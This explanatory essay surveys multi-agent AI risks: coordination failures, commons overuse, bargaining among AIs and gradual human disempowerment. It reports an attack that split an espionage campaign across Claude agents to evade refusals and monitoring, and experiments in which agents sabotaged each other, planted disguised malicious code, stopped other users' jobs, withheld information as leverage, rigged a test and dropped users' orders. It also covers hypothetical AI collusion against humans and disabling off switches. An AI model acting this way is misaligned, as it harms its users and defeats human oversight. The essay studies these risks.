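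Attackers can exploit the division of work. Anderson describes a hacking group that had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which it then gave to separate Claude agents. This got past the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

Developers still do little to test groups of agents. In August 2026 Anderson found that the reports published with new models included hardly any such tests, apart from Vending-Bench Arena and some basic ones for Claude Opus 5. Testers can't try every possible group and have to choose, since ten models can make up 2,002 different teams of five if models can repeat, even before anyone varies their roles or instructions. Developers could also divide work so that no agent's task changes the value of another's. Agrawal and colleagues proved that corrigibility carries over from single agents to groups in that case.

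## When one agent does better than many

In a single season of the two-firm fishing example, both agents are predictable and serve their owners faithfully, yet both firms would earn more if one agent decided for both.

### Failing without ill will

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collusion from two other ways a group of agents can fail. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to act together to achieve it. In *conflict*, agents whose goals partly differ end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.

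"Conflict" here has a broad meaning that includes both a war and two polite neighbours draining a shared well. Neither conflict nor miscoordination requires any agent to mean harm.

Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model to pull over to the right for ambulances, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Although both models had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the special training failed in only 2.

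Agents that can talk to each other miscoordinate too. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

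Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which could get worse as agents become better at pursuing their own goals.

Even when all the agents work for one user, a team may not be worth its cost. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on programming tasks, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons. The effect of using a team depends heavily on the task. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments in which it ranged from an 81 percent gain to a 70 percent loss.

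Teams do best on work that splits into separate parts. Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws and share what they learned. They found 266 flaws, while agents that searched alone found 21. But the team used about four times as much computation and could look in more places. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws for a given amount of computation.

### A hundred farms and one aquifer

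Suppose AI agents run the irrigation pumps on farms that share the same underground water. Pumping lowers the water level, which makes every unit cost more to lift. In this example, each unit is worth 90 minus the total number of units pumped, after the cost of lifting it.

A single agent running all the pumps would pump 45 units, each worth 45. The farms would get 2,025 in total, the most possible.

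Now suppose there are a hundred farms, and each has an agent that cares only about that farm. If they start by sharing the 45 units equally, each pumps 0.45. An agent that pumps one unit more gains about 43.6 for its farm and costs the other farms about 44.6 between them. Since it ignores their loss, it pumps. The others have the same reason to pump more, and in the Nash equilibrium each of *n* agents pumps 90/(*n* + 1) units. Each unit is then worth only 90/(*n* + 1), so the farms get a total of

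*n* × (90/(*n* + 1))².

This is the formula for the combined profit of the competing sellers in Cournot's market. *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* points out that Cournot's game is also the "tragedy of the commons", the overuse of a shared resource. The sellers' profits shrank as their number grew, but their customers gained more than the sellers lost. On the farms, nobody gains, because the lost value goes into lifting water from a greater depth.

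The *price of anarchy* measures losses of this kind. It is the ratio of the value of the best possible outcome to the value of the worst equilibrium, so a price of 1 means no loss. The last column of the table gives the price of anarchy in Cournot's market, counting the value to both buyers and sellers.

| Agents | Units pumped | Total value to farms | Price of anarchy, farms | Price of anarchy, market |
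|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 2,025 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 60 | 1,800 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 81.8 | 669 | 3.0 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 89.1 | 79 | 25.5 | 1.00 |

Adding agents makes the market almost perfectly efficient but ruins the farms, even though the agents behave the same way in both cases. Whether rivalry helps therefore depends on who bears its effects.

The economist H. Scott Gordon reached the farms' result for fisheries in 1954. He showed that if anyone may fish, competition uses up the whole surplus the fishery could have yielded, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts. Agents that meet repeatedly can avoid this outcome by punishing overuse. One careful group may also be enough to prevent it. In the model in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026), the policy of a single responsible population determines whether the resource survives as the number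 of greedy populations grows.

Language models have often failed to protect shared resources. Hammond and colleagues describe tests in which 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, managed a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best models, the resource collapsed in nearly half the runs. Self-interest may not fully explain these failures. *Draining the Energy Commons* interprets overuse by groups of AI agents as a failure of coordination, in which the agents' behaviour defeats their own purposes.

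### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how much people lose when each sends a separate agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several users' requests competed for something shared. In some runs, one agent served all the users. In others, each user had an agent, and the agents could message each other. In a third version, each user still had an agent, but the agents could not message each other.

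The table compares the first two arrangements for two Claude models. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable value.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
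| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth setting, users planned group meals and trips, and one of them made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The computing budget resembles the aquifer, but the agents failed differently. Between four and sixteen researchers had jobs that would start automatically overnight, and the budget was too small for all of them, so somebody had to stop the less important ones. In larger groups, most agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. Part of the budget then went to jobs that never finished. Without messages, the groups achieved 7 percent of the best value with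 Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

Agents running GPT and Qwen models were less passive. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents rarely did this, and Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually scored higher in runs with this interference than in other runs of the same scenario, though the owner of a stopped job might well call it sabotage.

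Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every group size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent, but groups of sixteen still didn't.

Adding a lead agent didn't always help. In the release queue, four users each wanted a software fix tested and merged before a deadline. In the hardest scenario, the tests needed 130 minutes on a machine that was free for only 105. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 65 percent of the best value, and adding a lead without further guidance cut this to 38 percent. With no lead, but with the release manager's priority list, the agents achieved 97 percent. Sonnet 5 agents reached 95 percent, but only when their instructions also told them to drop the last fix on the list. Each result comes from about five runs. The comparison also favors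 the groups, because the single agent, which scored 79 percent, never saw the list.

The clinic was fully booked, so an urgent patient could get in only if an agent moved somebody's routine appointment. Up to 52 agents took part, one for each caller. Opus 5 agents scored 81 percent when they could read shared notes but not message each other, and 70 percent when they could message. In the harder scenarios, details about each patient arrived over several calls, but in 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed such a patient, one agent had all the facts. The agents usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

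Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on what a patient's relatives said, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, well above the single agents, which had only the ordinary instructions. Much of this fix was about booking more firmly, so part of the original gap probably had little to do with coordination.

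With group meals and trips, the problem was unread messages. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had read it in only 47 to 67 percent of runs, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs and 62 percent of the failed Sonnet 5 runs then succeeded. When they reran the failures unchanged, 46 and 30 percent succeeded, and letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than the unchanged reruns.

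The study is good evidence that separate agents can do much worse than one, but the study's single agent was faithful to every user and knew all their requests. People with competing interests may not want to entrust everything to one agent, and they would be right to worry if it had goals of its own.

Separate agents also do better in some settings. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), each employee sent an agent to a market to swap a book. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about what their owners liked to read. A swap needs consent only from the people whose books change hands, whereas every job on a shared budget leaves less for everyone else.

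### Three agents with incompatible orders

The users in *Worse Together* could all accept a compromise, but in another experiment, Anthropic gave three instances of the same model tasks that couldn't all be completed. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and the program ran on a machine they shared. The instances started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model.

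The agents were only trying to finish an ordinary programming task, but with every model, they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to fight. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. Some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

The models differed in how the fights ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end at all. In other cases, all but one agent gave up. Agents that made a truce often apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

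The 98 percent figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some, a Mythos 5 agent first locked the others out and later undid the lockout, so a truce could follow a good deal of damage. Anthropic found that more capable models weren't always more cooperative and could use force more quickly.

A truce can also be bad for the users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language ran fastest and to keep the winner. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their users' orders, so the agents' cooperation caused an agency loss for those users.

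Anthropic didn't test a single agent with all three orders. Such an agent would presumably have noticed that they contradicted each other before it changed anything, and it would have had no other agents to sabotage. It still couldn't have given all three users what they asked for.

### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed every reason for agents to compete. Ten copies of one model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, scattered among the agents. An agent could send a copy of a piece at no cost and keep the original. Agents received the revenue from their own tasks but were all instructed to maximize the group's total. A simple program completed 204 tasks in twenty rounds by always asking for what it needed, sharing what others asked for and submitting finished tasks.

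To find out why models fell short of this, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. If the system makes all the requests, a low score suggests the agents aren't sharing. If the system answers all the requests, a low score suggests they aren't asking or submitting properly. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
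|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could do the work but withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3, which wrote about holding information back or using it as leverage in 39 percent of its private notes. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though it had nothing to bargain for.

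The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95 percent of the requests it received when nothing was automated. Its output fell by two thirds when the system began making requests on its behalf. The system sent these requests to every agent that held a piece, in every round, and the number of messages may have confused o3-mini.

The eight models in the study all date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But more capable models did not reliably cooperate better, and the remedy that worked depended on the problem. Paying the sender a bonus of 10 percent of a task's value for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Spelling out the three steps of asking, sharing and submitting doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output but reduced Sonnet 4's by 15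 percent.

### What better design can remove

Suppose two agents at one firm can save their files in a new format or an old one. The firm gets 10 if both use the new format, 4 if both use the old one and nothing if they differ. Either matching choice is an equilibrium. If neither agent chooses at random, the price of anarchy is 10/4, or 2.5.

The *price of stability* compares the best possible outcome with the best equilibrium rather than the worst, as *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) explains. It is 1 for the two formats. The agents can reach the best outcome and will stay there, so a single message or a house rule is enough to get them there. Design can fix failures of this kind, such as the unread lunch requests and the drivers who pulled over to opposite sides.

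For a hundred farms, the price of stability is 25.5, the same as the price of anarchy, because there is only one equilibrium. Messages alone won't help, since any agent that promised to pump less would gain by breaking its promise. The design has to change what each agent gains from pumping. A fee of 45 per unit, with the proceeds returned to the farms in equal shares, brings the total pumped back to 45 units. Each farm then gets 20.25 instead of 0.79, even though its agent is as selfish as before.

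But the fee, like the rules of a market, needs an enforcer with authority over everyone. The lead agent in *Worse Together* similarly moved budget decisions back towards one agent. Farms with more land will also want a larger share of the refund, and no choice of fee settles how to divide it.

The release queue fell between these cases. Each user wanted a different fix merged, but the agents had been instructed to let the least important fix wait, and they followed the manager's list even when it put their own user last. Agents that cared only about their own users would have had reason to ignore the list or exaggerate how urgent their fix was, so a remedy that works on accommodating agents may fail on less accommodating ones.

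Developers could instead try to train agents to care about one another. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found that some models already behave as if they do, and that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family. The researchers warn that this could also make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate. The same training might therefore reduce conflict between users' agents but increase collusion between an agent and its monitor.

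No such training would have satisfied all three users, because each wanted the same program rewritten in a different language and someone had to refuse at least two of them.

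## Whether competition among AI systems protects people

Most of the agents in these experiments worked for somebody. People would be in a weaker position among AI systems that had their own goals and were more capable than any human. Writers disagree about whether having several such systems instead of one would then help.

### If one AI in ten is on people's side

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people are less likely to lose all their power in a multipolar world. They imagine that each new superintelligent AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, but if many AIs survive, about a tenth will share human values and can advocate for people. People may also gain some influence by joining coalitions of AIs, as small countries do in international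 politics.

Long wars between AIs could kill people even if many of the AIs wished them well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively prefer a multipolar world.

Their preference depends heavily on the assumption that each AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If a friendly tenth is enough to protect people unless a long war breaks out, a multipolar world is safer than a single AI as long as the chance of such a war is below 90 percent. If each AI had an 80 percent chance of sharing human values, the chance of war would have to be below 20 percent. So the argument should appeal most to people who expect developers to do badly at giving AIs the right goals. But if a friendly tenth isn't enough, a large group of AIs is worse than a single one, because the chance of safety falls from 10 percent to almost zero.

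Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask which of the two worlds is more likely. In their simplest model, the first sufficiently powerful AI tries to disable the next one. It succeeds if its attack takes less time to prepare than its head start plus the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. The second AI is almost always ready in time if the head start is about 15 days, the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes 3. It is almost never ready if the head start is 60 days and the attack takes 6 days to prepare.

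They argue provisionally that attacks will take less time to prepare than defences, and less time than the head start. Either condition would let a single AI win, so the world they consider safer is not the likely outcome in their model. The model also assumes that AIs fight rather than bargain, but people could join a coalition only if AIs bargained.

### What people add to a bargain

A small bargaining game shows when a coalition would have a use for people. The players are two AI systems and people, who count as one player. No player can secure anything alone. The two AIs together can secure everything there is to divide, which is set to 1, and so can all three players together. People and either AI can secure *w*, which is at most 1. A division is stable if no group would do better by leaving, as in the core of Debreu and Scarf's economy.

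The AIs can secure 1 without people, so a stable division must give them at least 1 between them, which leaves nothing for people. Each AI must also get at least *w*, or people could make it a better offer. The two AIs' shares can't total more than 1, so a stable division is possible only if *w* is at most one half.

If *w* is 0.4, for example, the AIs can't settle on shares of 0.7 and 0.3, because people could offer the second AI 0.35 and keep 0.05. But shares of 0.5 each are stable. The possibility of allying with people helps the weaker AI get a larger share, but people still get nothing.

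If *w* is more than one half, no division is stable. Suppose *w* is 0.8 and the AIs have agreed to take half each. People offer the first AI 0.6 and keep 0.2. The second AI now has nothing, so it offers people 0.3 and keeps 0.5. The first AI then offers the second 0.6 and keeps 0.4, and people get nothing again. People have influence in this case, but they can rely on it only if they can make a deal binding while they are part of it.

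These results reflect a general rule that a party's stable share can't exceed what it adds to the rest. A party adds the difference between what everyone can secure together and what the others can secure without it. If it got more than that, the others would have less than they could get by themselves, and they would leave. Brandenburger and Stuart's *Value-Based Business Strategy* (1996) applies the rule to companies and shows that, under certain conditions, a firm's "added value" limits how much it can capture from its dealings with suppliers and buyers.

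People add nothing in this game because the AIs can secure everything without them. Having a thousand AIs instead of two wouldn't change that, however fiercely they competed.

The result reverses if the AIs need something that only people have. Suppose the two AIs can secure nothing without people, while people and either AI can secure a value of 1. Neither AI then adds anything, because the other could take its place, so the only stable division gives people everything. With just one AI, any split between it and people would be stable. A second AI therefore greatly helps people who hold something scarce that the AIs need, as the second garage helps a car owner with money, but it doesn't help people who have nothing the AIs need.

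### A law the AIs need for themselves

People might still own property after their work has lost its value. In *Prefer law to values*, Hanson treats that property as a retirement income, which would be safe if the AIs' own law also covered people.

The bargaining game shows that the law would have to stop the AIs from taking people's property. Suppose people own land worth 0.2, in addition to the 1 that the AIs can secure. If the law protects the land, people can secure 0.2 alone and they add exactly 0.2 to the total, so every stable division gives them 0.2. If the AIs can take the land, they can secure 1.2 without people, who again get nothing.

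Hanson's argument therefore needs a reason for the AIs not to take people's property. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Katja Grace first considers when theft would seem to benefit an AI. It does if the property's value to the AI, minus the cost of taking it, is greater than the value of what its owner would produce with it. If a field is worth 100 to an AI and its owner would produce only 5 with it, the AI gains by taking the field unless doing so costs at least 95. More capable AIs would probably get more out of the field and find it easier to seize, so most of that cost would have to come from the law.

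Several AIs could have a reason to maintain such a law that a lone AI would lack. They would need property rights and contracts to trade with one another, and an AI that seized people's land might alarm the others, because it could seize theirs next. A lone AI would have nobody to trade with and no use for courts. This seems a better argument for a multipolar world than the one about coalitions, because it doesn't require people to be useful allies.

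However, the AIs could agree on an exception. "Property is safe unless a human owns it" is a clear rule, and no AI would have to fear for its own property under it. Human legal systems have often denied property rights to one group while enforcing them for everyone else. A commenter on Hanson's post added that the law would have to stop anyone from centralizing power, which is hard if the strongest parties enforce it.

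### Whether AIs would side with each other

In the 2022 online discussion of Drexler's proposal, Jacob Cannell argued that AIs with different goals have no more reason to side with each other than with people. He reasoned that they all compete for control of the same resources, so any alliance between them is temporary. If there were two AIs, he thought people would be as likely to ally with one of them as the AIs would be to ally with each other.

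Yudkowsky answered with the argument used against mutual checking, that AIs with different goals can still cooperate if they all gain by it and can model one another. A commenter called TekhneMakre gave the example of two AIs that might both prefer to kill all humans and then flip a coin for the universe, because otherwise the humans might switch them both off. Both AIs could gain from this deal if their goals merely differed, but not if their interests were exactly opposed. Cannell accepted the logic but thought it very unlikely that both AIs would lose.

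Much of the argument was about whether the AIs' interests are exactly opposed. The bargaining game suggests that people's usefulness as allies matters more. Cannell's symmetry holds if *w* is 1, because any two of the three parties can then secure everything and no alliance is more natural than another. If *w* is below one half, the AIs can share everything between them, even though each would rather have it all.

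Cannell partly conceded this, agreeing that if AIs were that much better than people at modelling one another, people would probably have little power and be irrelevant as coalition partners. The discussion began by assuming twenty AIs much smarter than people, and in that case Yudkowsky and TekhneMakre have the better argument. Cannell might well be right about weaker AIs, which still depend on people for electricity and chips. An off switch also gives people something to bargain with, but the AIs would share an interest in disabling it.

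Cannell's other argument is stronger. If several AIs are partly on people's side, they may form a coalition whose aims are better for people than those of any one member. For example, one AI might want to preserve people but eliminate their pleasure, and another might want to preserve people but increase it. A natural compromise is to preserve people and leave their pleasure alone. This works only if the AIs' aims are flawed in different ways, which is doubtful for models with similar training. Even then, people would be safe mainly because of what some of the AIs wanted, and less because of competition.

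### Companies that stop asking their boards

People could also lose control without an alliance or attempted coup against them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies adopting software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The managers soon let it run their staff directly, and companies that resist automation fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade among themselves, faster than regulators can follow.

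In a scenario where AI systems run competing companies, people get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. In one version, countries with strict rules loosen them to avoid losing business. By the time people realize the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out, because the machines don't need them.

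Critch describes variations in which engineers may lose their jobs before managers do, and banks may either automate or lose the companies' business. The outcome is the same, much as a group walking to a restaurant gets there no matter who is in front. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down one AI or company may not be enough, because the pressure to produce would remain and others would respond to it.

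Readers who discussed the post with Critch doubted that this could happen if each company's AI served its owners. They argued that a faithful AI could produce just as efficiently and pay the proceeds to shareholders, and that it would presumably act if they were running out of food. Critch replied that boards would give up control bit by bit. Meetings in which the AI checks its plans with the board slow the company down, so the board cancels them, although every board would prefer that all of them kept meeting. The boards are in the same position as the two fishing firms. An agreement to keep meeting would help them, but antitrust law, which is meant to prevent collusion, might forbid it.

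The harm also depends on how much growth a company gives up by looking after people. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other spends enough on people to cut its growth to 9 percent. After a century, the first company is about two and a half times as large as the second. But the second has grown about 5,500-fold, so the people who depend on it are hardly poor. They are in danger if the larger company can take what they own, or can outbid them for things in fixed supply, such as farmland. Critch's story therefore works only if property is insecure or if looking after people slows growth by much more than one percentage point.

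### When nobody needs people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the worry from companies to states and culture. The paper argues that these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without people. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to pay for labour. A state that needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers has reason to educate them and listen to them, while a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has much less reason to do so. Harmful ideologies have also been limited because they die out if they destroy the communities that hold them, but this limit doesn't apply to an ideology that AIs can spread by themselves.

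In the bargaining game, people's added value falls as AIs replace them. This can happen even if no AI seeks power and the AIs don't coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities, for instance because AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy.

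*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Delegating decisions to AIs isn't enough to meet that definition.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), replies that people would lose their wages but keep their capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AIs do earn wages, competition may hold those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, since anyone can add more of them by building more computers. Competition among AIs would then protect people, or at least those who own capital. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent.

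Davidson also doubts that competition could force the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies to give up their power. If their AIs were truthful, these leaders would foresee the danger, and they are few enough to agree on a response. Davidson guesses that all of humanity losing power after developers have solved the technical problem of alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

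This is a good defence of the claim that some people would keep their power. But Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital, and so concedes most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for everyone else. This problem doesn't show up in the bargaining game because the game treats people as one party. A share large enough to support everyone may belong to a few people, and an efficient market won't redistribute it.

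*How to Count AIs*, which proposes letting AIs run corporations that own property, offers a political remedy. Governments could redistribute income to people who lose their jobs, and people could still vote and regulate AI. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* compares answers like this to a shell game. States can regulate the economy, culture can influence states, and economic power can shape culture, so each problem seems to have a solution somewhere else. But all three come to rely less on people at the same time.

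Jedlička (2026) raises a more sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. In these scenarios, society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people would organize and fight back, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrived. This makes a smooth decline less plausible. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so this kind of opposition will be most effective early on. So will bargaining over redistribution, since people have the most to offer before AIs can replace them.

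### Bad deals that seemed fair

Davidson expects AIs to invest people's money and represent their interests. Competition between the suppliers of such AIs protects customers only if customers can tell when an AI is serving them badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that this may be difficult.

Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and what they might buy. Each employee then had a Claude agent with $100 to spend, which listed items and bargained on the company's messaging platform without consulting the employee again.

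Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

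The table shows how people did with Opus compared with Haiku.

| | With Opus | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.1 more | Yes |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher | No |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.2 points higher | No |

The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price on each deal. In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was. Owners couldn't make up the difference by telling their agents to bargain hard. Those instructions had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the sellers who gave them.

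The participants judged the results of all four markets before they learned which one was real or how the markets differed. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

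Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The evidence is limited, because a split of 17 to 11 is consistent with chance but also with a modest ability to tell the difference. The stakes were also low, since a person made about five deals on average and worse prices would have cost them around $14. People might be more attentive when selling a house.

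But attention alone wouldn't have helped the owner of the bike, who couldn't have known that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic could measure the gap because it ran the same market several times with different agents, which an ordinary customer can't do. Independent testers could run such comparisons and publish the results so that people would know which agents to avoid, but anyone who couldn't afford a better agent would still get the worse deals.
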